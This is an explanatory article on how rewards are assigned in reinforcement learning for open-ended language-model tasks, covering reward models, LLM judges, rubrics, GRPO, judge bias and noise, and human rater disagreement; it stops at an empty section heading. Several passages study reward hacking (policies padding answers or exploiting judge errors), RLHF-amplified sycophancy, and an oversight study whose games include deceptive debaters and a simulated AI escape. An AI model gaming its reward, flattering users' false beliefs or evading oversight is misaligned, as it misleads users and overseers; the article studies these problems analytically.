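# Bias, judge capability and cost in reward signals for open-ended tasks

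## How open-ended answers are given a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a separate process gives that output a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply this method after a model has learned to predict text. It has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A computer cannot check essays, summaries, research plans or advice in the same way, so the reward for these open-ended tasks has to come from a judgement of quality. Developers get that judgement from people, from a model trained on people's preferences, or from a second language model with grading instructions. Each of these has systematic biases, lacks the ability to detect some faults, and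 requires money or computing time for every answer it grades.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, a rollout is an answer it writes during training, and the reward source is whatever scores that answer. In each training step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The answers differ because a language model picks each word at random from a range of likely continuations. The reward source scores every answer, and the algorithm then makes the wording of the better-scoring answers a little more probable and the wording of the others a little less. A run repeats this with the updated policy and new prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

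Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the aim of the whole procedure in one line:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(q, a)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $q$ for a prompt, $a$ for an answer sampled from the policy, $R$ for the reward source and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over prompts and answers. Training searches for the $\theta$ that maximizes the average reward. The formula has no separate term for quality, so the algorithm cannot distinguish an error in $R$ from the intended goal.

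When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can assign the reward. For example, if the problem is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the policy writes out its working, and the program compares the last line with 5,050 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The check takes very little compute, always gives the same result for the same answer, and isn't affected by style.

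Suppose instead that a 34-year-old nurse with two children asks whether to accept an offer from a law school. Two good answers may recommend opposite things. Their quality depends on whether the salary figures are right, whether the advice accounts for savings and childcare, and how things turn out ten years later. Experienced careers advisers would not all rank the answers the same way. Any score given to such an answer is an estimate. Researchers call it a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developer wants, and they call it reward hacking when training raises the proxy without raising the quality.

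### Human comparisons and reward models

The most direct way to get a judgement is to ask a person. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten because two annotators who would score the same answer 6 and 8 may still agree on which of two answers is better. Comparisons can also accumulate quickly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gathered about 30,000 votes in a month from a website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and voted before learning the models' names.

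Grading every rollout by hand is impractical. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a training run, small by industrial standards, that trains a policy with 8 billion parameters on 2,560 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and three passes through the prompts, which produces 61,440 answers. At five minutes per answer, one person would need more than 5,000 hours to grade them, and each training step would have to wait for 128 verdicts.

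Developers therefore collect comparisons once and fit a reward model to them. They usually start from an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[\,r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\,]\big)}$$

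An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and chooses answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and $P$ is its estimate of the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. $P$ is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_w$ leads by one point and 95% when it leads by three. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the data. The correction is large for comparisons the reward model gets badly wrong and almost zero for those it already predicts with confidence.

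The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The formula also places all annotators on a single scale of quality. The reward model learns the same one-point lead whether 73% of annotators prefer an answer because it is slightly better or because they want brevity while the rest want detail. Anything that influenced the annotators' choices also affects $r$, whether or not it was a good reason to prefer an answer.

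As an example of research scale, *RRC* (2026) trained reward models on 40,500 labelled comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset, starting from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The dataset also includes the annotators' written feedback, so *RRC* could use it to train both a model that outputs a score directly and a "generative" reward model that writes an assessment before giving its score.

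### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in text. It may need no preference data of its own, since a developer can prompt an existing model. Zheng and colleagues described the formats still in use.

In pointwise grading, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading, the judge reads one answer and returns a score. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution where one exists. Zheng and colleagues note that a pointwise judge may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. Pairwise grading is better at distinguishing similar answers, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. For eight rollouts, pointwise grading takes eight judge calls, while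 comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The developer must also convert the pairwise wins and losses into a score, such as the share of comparisons each answer won.

A rubric breaks the verdict into parts. It lists criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted sum

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, m_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

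where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $m_k$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 if it does not. The division only keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the nurse's question a rubric might give weight 4 to a realistic account of the cost of the degree, 3 to the effect on the children, 2 to a concrete next step and 1 to plain language. An answer that covers the cost and the children but offers no next step and hides behind jargon earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

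When there are thousands of prompts, another language model usually writes these lists. In *MatrixReward*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five weighted criteria per prompt after seeing the prompt and four existing answers, and a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did the judging. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the appeal of named criteria is that a developer can inspect them, which is hard to do with a single number. But the paper also treats the rubric as the objective that the policy optimises, which makes gaps in the rubric a problem. If no criterion in the nurse's rubric covers the accuracy of the salary figures, even a competent judge will give full marks to an answer that invents them.

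### What developers report using

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 by Chinese developers, who publish more of this detail than most, show judges and rubrics taking over work that reward models used to do. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI combined answer-key rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward" for open-ended domains, so the model grades its own answers. Nain (2025), in a summary also titled *Kimi K2*, describes a critic that ranks answers by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rubrics. Human preferences still play a part, since Moonshot first taught the model to judge using a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data, according to the commentary *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). The company's later report, *Kimi K3* (2026), presents reinforcement learning across several domains as a highlight of post-training, but that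 description does not specify who grades the answers. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as that reward model, learning to judge and to answer together. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to separate specialist models, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. The company claims highly robust scoring from a minimal set of human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with the reward models it dropped. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds Qwen3 and GLM-5 to these examples, the latter with criteria such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues, and warns that developers often document these practices only in part.

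### How scores become updates

DeepSeek and *MatrixReward* both use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the group of rollouts as its own yardstick. Yang and colleagues give the formula for the advantage, the number that decides how strongly an answer pulls on the policy:

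$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose a judge scores four answers to the nurse 3, 5, 6 and 6. The mean is 5, and the deviations from it are −2, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares average 1.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. Dividing the deviations by it gives advantages of about −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. The update makes the answer that scored 3 less likely and both answers that scored 6 more likely, while the answer that scored 5 has no effect. Two further terms limit the size of each update and penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point.

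The policy learns only from score differences within the group. A judge that takes two points off every answer produces the same advantages as one that doesn't. If all four answers score 6, all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them, however accurate the scores are. Dividing by the spread means that a difference of a tenth of a point can push the policy about as hard as a difference of several points. For example, scores of 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 yield advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A reward source can therefore be badly calibrated in absolute terms and still train the policy well, provided that it orders the answers to each prompt correctly. Errors in that order train the policy to favor worse answers over better ones.

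### Bias, capability and cost

Evaluation bias is a consistent error that rewards a feature of answers by more than it adds to their quality. Length is the standard example. Suppose the weakest of the four answers to the nurse, which deserved a 3, is also by far the longest, and the judge overrates long answers and gives it a 7. The scores are now 7, 5, 6 and 6, and the advantages are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Training makes the worst answer more likely and a middling one, whose score has not changed, less likely, while the two best answers have no effect on the update.

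The training scores cannot show this because they come from the same judge. Researchers check the finished policy with a reference judge, a stronger or independent evaluator that took no part in the training. The reference judge also makes errors, and it is not always independent. In *MatrixReward*, the Qwen model that supplied the rewards also scored the benchmarks, so an error in its scoring would have inflated both the rewards and the benchmark results.

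A judge can also fail because it cannot tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, which is called the judge-capability bottleneck. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child. One answer states the right dose and another states ten times as much, in equally calm and well-organised prose. A judge that does not know the correct dose gives both a 6. It does not prefer the dangerous answer, but the score does not reflect the error, so the policy learns about tone, layout or whatever else the judge can distinguish, and nothing about doses. An instruction to disregard length may reduce a bias towards long answers, but supplying a missing fact requires something more, such as a reference answer. A judge can also misjudge answers to a question it is able to answer itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, misjudged an elementary mathematics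 problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it.

Cost is the most obvious of the three limits. A reward model scores an answer in one pass through its network, whereas a reasoning judge writes out its thinking first, which may take a page of text. At 500 words per rollout, a run the size of the one in *MatrixReward* would require about 30 million words of grading. A developer with a fixed budget would have to use fewer prompts, fewer rollouts or a smaller policy to make room for this, and whether that is worthwhile depends on actual prices and run times.

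Random error, or judge noise, is different from bias. A judge that scores one answer 5, 7, 6 and 6 on four readings is noisy, and the average of 6 is more reliable than any single reading. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve the error but cost four times as much as one. Noise does the most harm when the answers are nearly equal in quality, because GRPO then scales up small accidental differences in score into full-sized updates. Averaging does not reduce bias. If a judge overrates length, the average of a hundred readings will have little noise but will still be too high for long answers.

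Whether a judge's error acts as bias or noise can depend on the design of the test. Many judges favour whichever answer they read first, which is a bias if the same answer always comes first. Zheng and colleagues suggest either asking twice with the order reversed and counting a win only if both verdicts agree, or randomising the order so that the preference evens out over many comparisons, as noise would. Changing the order doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position, so a policy that gains reward by writing more can continue to do so.

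## What formal models predict about a biased or weak judge

Repeating a judgement or swapping the order of two answers removes some of a judge's errors and leaves others in place. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in one equation, which splits the judge's score into three parts:

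$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

$J$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. $B$ also includes the effect of faults the judge cannot detect. If a tenfold error in a child's dose should lower an answer's score by five points and the judge misses it, $B$ is +5 for that answer. Wang and colleagues use the same symbols to define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

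### Averaging makes a biased order more certain

Suppose a judge adds half a point for every 100 words. Answer A deserves a 6 and has 200 words, so the judge gives it 7 on average. Answer B deserves a 5 and has 600 words, so it gets 8 on average. If each score also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point, A beats B about 24% of the time when each answer is scored once. Averaging eight scores per answer cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √8, to about 0.35 points, and A then wins only about 2% of the time. The developer pays eight times as much, and the judge prefers the worse answer more often because averaging reduces the noise but not the length bias.

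GRPO responds only to score differences within a group, so any part of the bias that raises every score equally has no effect on the policy. If all the answers to a prompt have 400 words, each gains two points and the gain cancels. But sampled answers nearly always differ in length, so the length bias usually does affect training. With this judge, 200 extra words raise the score as much as one point of quality, and a policy can probably learn to pad an answer sooner than it can learn more law.

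The assumption most likely to fail here is that the score is a sum of its parts. On a ten-point scale, a bonus for length must level off, and a judge may reward length in a well-argued answer but not in a rambling one. A developer also cannot measure $B$ from an ordinary training run, because nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by adding a known bonus to an existing judge's scores.

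### How a biased reward moves the policy

A policy is a probability distribution over possible answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how training shifts this distribution when the reward favours agreement. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores the answers.

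Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards reward. An optimiser that solved this exactly would multiply the starting probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

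$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{0}[\,e^{\beta r}\,]$$

$\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over answers from the starting policy, and dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Now let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it, so that the average of $g$ is the share of sycophantic answers. Under the new policy that share is $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old share gives the change:

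$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The numerator is a covariance and $Z$ is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines the direction of drift. Sycophancy rises if, among the answers the policy writes before training, those that endorse the user tend to have higher reward weights.

When $\beta$ is small, the weight is close to $1 + \beta r$. With $p$ for the starting share of agreeing answers, the change is then approximately

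$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

which yields what Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition: weak optimisation increases sycophancy on a prompt when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure flu, and the starting policy agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores 6, every correction scores 5 and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, about 2.7, and the share rises from 30% to 54%. With the two scores exchanged, it falls to 14%. A policy that agrees only 1% of the time to begin with would still agree less than 3% of the time after training on the unfavourable scores, because $p(1-p)$ is almost zero.

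A developer who compares only average scores can wrongly predict whether strong optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose all corrections score 5.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 5 and 1% score 10. The agreeing answers have a lower average, 5.05, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces sycophancy. At $\beta = 1$, the rare answers that score 10 get enough exponential weight that training increases sycophancy.

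Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. The gap can therefore be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer one agreeing answer to nine different corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The first nine comparisons contribute about 0.41 each in log-odds and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction overall. If the raters' choices do not fit the formula, the bias guarantees a positive gap only when it exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's prediction error.

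Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers when the user is mistaken. The penalty is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers under the starting policy. In the flu example, the penalty is one point, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training. But the developer needs a program that detects agreement and a way to know which users are wrong, and a policy under training can exploit the detector's errors as it exploits a judge's. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty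 when selecting among finished answers.

They tested the diagnosis on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward, which they counted as a positive gap. They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Best-of-N does not update the policy, so this result tests the effect of selection, not training. The only evidence on training is one comparison, in which a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its predecessor. That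 can happen even though most prompts had a negative gap, because prompts count for more in the average when the gap is wide and the starting policy is undecided between agreeing and correcting.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. The second assumption is less realistic, because it means the answers to each prompt can be adjusted separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so agreement learned on the minority of prompts with a positive gap could spread to prompts where the reward favours correction.

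### Accurate scores that barely differ

Ranking answers correctly does not guarantee fast training either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs a reward model orders correctly, and reward variance measures how widely its scores spread over the answers a given policy is likely to write.

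Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. When scores barely differ, the gradient that drives each update almost vanishes, and it cannot recover quickly because its rate of change is also tiny. A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One is perfectly accurate but gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, so true quality rises arbitrarily slowly. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a single good answer a far higher score than everything else, so quality rises fast, provided the starting policy has a reasonable chance of writing that answer.

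Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. A reward model that only detects whether an essay has a thesis statement can improve a policy that often omits one, but not a policy that always includes one, because all of that policy's essays get the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can work better than another for one starting policy and worse for a different one, so no ranking of reward models by accuracy alone can hold for all policies.

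To test this, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. They built several reward models of varying accuracy, and one that kept the ground truth's exact ranking but compressed its scores. After all scores were put on a common scale, the compressed model had a variance of 0.11, and training with it raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training with much less accurate models. One of those had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, although these figures come from a handful of reward models. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate models levelled off sooner and could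 reverse.

In these experiments, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training. The reward model trained only on the dataset's stored answers ranked 76% of such answers correctly but only 59% of the policy's own. The model trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63% of the stored answers and 66% of the policy's own correctly. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models that were accurate on stored answers but inaccurate on the policy's own were ineffective for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

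It is less clear how far the bound applies to GRPO. Suppose an accurate judge scores four answers, from worst to best, 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03, while a second judge scores them 4, 7, 6 and 9, swapping the middle two. The second judge's scores have 26,000 times the variance, and under the theorem the accurate judge's minimum training time is about 30 times as long. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two judges produce advantages of similar size, and the assumption that raw score differences set the size of each update fails. Razin and colleagues nonetheless report that the practical implications hold for GRPO. One possible reason is judge noise, which easily exceeds gaps of a hundredth of a point.

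### What a weaker judge can save

The formal models so far do not settle what happens when the policy becomes better at the task than the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study this case for evaluation, where the aim is to estimate a model's average score. They treat expert verdicts as the ground truth, but these cost much more than the judge's verdicts.

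The standard remedy for judge bias is to combine the two. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and on 100 of them that experts have also checked, the judge passes 80 and the experts pass 70. The developer estimates the judge's bias at ten percentage points and reports a pass rate of 70%. The judge supplies a large sample and the experts supply the correction. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many judge verdicts the developer collects, the best estimator of this kind makes each expert label worth at most

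$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert's verdict and the judge's. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and $\tau_{\max}$ at most 2. The developer can save half of the expert labels and no more.

An example shows why the correlation is so low. A model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge grades 90% of them correctly. It fails all 100 bad answers but also 100 good ones. Half of its 200 fail verdicts are mistakes, so a failure from this judge is weak evidence of a fault. $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and one expert label used with the judge is as informative as 1.8 labels without it. If the judge's 100 errors are split evenly between good and bad answers, that figure drops to about 1.25. As the model improves, its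 real faults become rarer, and the judge's mistakes can more easily outnumber them.

The proof assumes that scores are pass or fail, that the developer draws the expert-labelled answers at random, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for judges that return a probability instead of a verdict, but only for the standard estimator. They measured the factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended chat, and it stayed below two in nearly every case. The clearest exception was a leading model judging a far weaker one.

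Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, allow the estimate to be biased. They use the expert labels to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias when the range is wrong. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% when they separately treated answers on which the judge was more and less confident. The gains were largest where expert labels were scarce. If the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels, which does not change the order of magnitude of labels needed.

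On open-ended tasks, the premise most likely to fail is that the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's success rate. In a pairwise test, the success rate is the model's share of wins against other models, so the theorem does not cover a model that wins 60% of its comparisons if the judge agrees with experts 80% of the time. Recognising a good essay may also be easier than writing one. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. The MT-Bench results suggest that the theorem's figure can hold even when its premise fails, but they cover only six models and one judge.

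The theorem has little direct bearing on rewards. Training needs the right order among answers to one prompt, not an accurate average over many prompts. A bias correction that shifts every score equally leaves that order unchanged, so it cannot repair a reward. The theorem's limit does apply to checking the trained policy, which still requires a similar number of expert labels once the policy is better than the judge.

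A smaller result in the same paper bears more directly on training. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by whether they match its answers. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It matches the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so the judge gives it 95. Model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, and the judge gives it 85. The judge ranks X above Y even though Y is more accurate, and using its marks as a reward would train a policy to reproduce the judge's errors. A complete reversal requires yes-or-no answers and models that are right wherever the judge is right, but the risk exists whenever a judge marks against its own answers.

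### Oversight as a function of the capability gap

Dorner and colleagues compare a judge with a model on a single task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose curves for how the outcome changes as either side becomes more capable. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, as chess players do, and the Guard wins with probability

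$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, a deficit of 200 points gives it 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives it 9%.

A second equation connects skill at the game with general capability. Below some threshold, a model is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference. Between that threshold and a higher one, skill rises linearly with capability. Above the higher threshold, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so its skill stays flat. If this describes judges, a developer who pays for a stronger one gets better rewards only in the middle region. The slope of each player's line matters as much as the capability gap between them. If a Guard gains half a point of skill for each point of general capability while the Houdini's skill does not change, making the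 Guard 400 points more capable raises its chance of winning from 50% to 76%.

Of the four games that Engels and colleagues tested, debate is the closest to grading answers. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, in the role of the Guard, picks a winner without seeing the source text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, but on a fourth, capability made little difference to either side. In a game about hidden flaws in computer code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, though their working flaws were no harder to detect.

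Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the initial overseer, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers. The figures were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The debate figure is much higher than the others but only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin.

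The weakest assumption is that a single number captures general capability. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, so they partly reflect what visitors like. A judge with an excellent rating may still not know the right dose of a medicine for a small child. Engels and colleagues also leave training to future work. Their games set fixed models against each other, but in a training run the policy changes and the judge usually does not. A judge that starts out as capable as the policy can therefore fall behind it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since each update reinforces whichever answers the judge overrated.

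## Human raters: controlled studies and the GPT-4o case

The formal models show what follows if a judge is biased or weak. Experiments are needed to find out how far human raters fit that description. The answer matters even to developers who buy few human labels, because reward models learn from human comparisons and researchers usually check LLM judges against human comparisons too.

### How often raters agree

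Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairwise comparisons. Raters in published studies do better, but sometimes only slightly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers. Wu's own 50 participants matched the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test built on emotional conversations, agreement between pairs of the three raters averaged 57.6%, and one pair agreed on only 49.1% of comparisons. *TaP* (2025) reports much higher agreement, nearly 80% on 300 samples. Agreement also depends on the answers being compared, since almost everyone agrees when one is plainly worse.

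Experts also disagree with each other. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business professionals graded six models' answers to questions about European management decisions, with two experts on each answer. The two experts' rankings correlated at 0.34 on Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, they agreed on 67% of pairs. Rankings derived from a checklist of specific requirements correlated somewhat better, at 0.43.

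Raters also agree less when a judgment takes more work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in model outputs. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer and 0.64 on whether the answer contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Error or taste

Raters can disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ, and both can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each rater independently finds it 75.5% of the time. Two raters are then both right or both wrong with probability 0.755² + 0.245², or 63%, which is the agreement rate for HH-RLHF. They would also agree 63% of the time if nobody made mistakes but 75.5% of people preferred one kind of answer and the rest preferred the other. Buying more labels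 improves the reward if the cause is error, since a majority vote of five raters finds the better answer 90% of the time. If the cause is taste, more labels only measure the majority's taste more precisely, and the policy learns to give a quarter of its users the answer they like less.

Real datasets contain both systematic and random disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a manual analysis of two datasets, traces many disagreements to the layout of the answer, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. A survey, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. One test is whether raters are consistent with themselves, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using an annotator's inconsistency ratio to check whether the recorded preferences are valid.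 In *EuroExec*, an expert's ranking correlated at 0.67 to 0.77 with the rankings implied by the same expert's checklist and rubric scores, far above the correlation between experts. This suggests that experts have stable personal standards, although a first impression of each answer could also have shaped all three measures.

Some developers discard samples on which raters disagreed strongly, as Nvidia did in the released version of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. The remaining labels are more consistent, but they provide less evidence about the questions that divide people, and a reward model trained on them still has to score answers to those questions.

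Labeling errors do the most damage on pairs whose two answers have similar scores. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately reversing some labels. Reversing 30% of the labels on the pairs with the narrowest score gaps changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs. A developer might not notice moderate damage, since reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers did not halve until 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

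Wu also questions whether people have settled preferences to record. After participants chose an answer, Wu sometimes showed them the other one on the next page as their choice and asked for reasons. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many defended the answer they had rejected. But the participants made their choices before the swap, and the next page no longer showed the two answers side by side. The experiment therefore shows that people's explanations are unreliable and that they hold these preferences loosely, but not that the original labels were wrong.

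Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study tasks on which more than one rating is reasonable, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. The usual form makes a rater pick one option. They compare it with a form on which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply, and they relate the two for each item by

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^{*}$$

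where $\theta^*$ is the share of raters who would accept each set of options after careful thought, $E$ describes lapses of attention, $F$ describes how a rater who accepts several options picks one, and $O$ is the distribution of recorded choices. Genuine disagreement sits in $\theta^*$ and error in $E$. The usual form records only $O$, and very different values of $\theta^*$ can produce the same $O$.

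Suppose raters must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. Of these raters, 30% consider only "yes" reasonable, 40% consider only "no" reasonable, and the other 30% would accept either but choose "no" when forced, so 30% of the recorded votes are "yes". One LLM judge accepts only "yes", only "no" or either in the same proportions as the raters, but it answers "yes" whenever it would accept either. It therefore returns 60% "yes" and appears inaccurate. Another judge never accepts both answers and returns 30% "yes", which matches the recorded votes perfectly. A developer who compares forced choices selects the second judge, even though it misses half of the 60% of raters who would accept the label "toxic".

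Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge selected by the standard method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy. The result covers only one dataset and one property, and they did not train a policy with either judge. But the same mechanism applies to preference data, where a rater who finds two answers equally good and cannot declare a tie must choose on some other basis.

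### What raters reward besides quality

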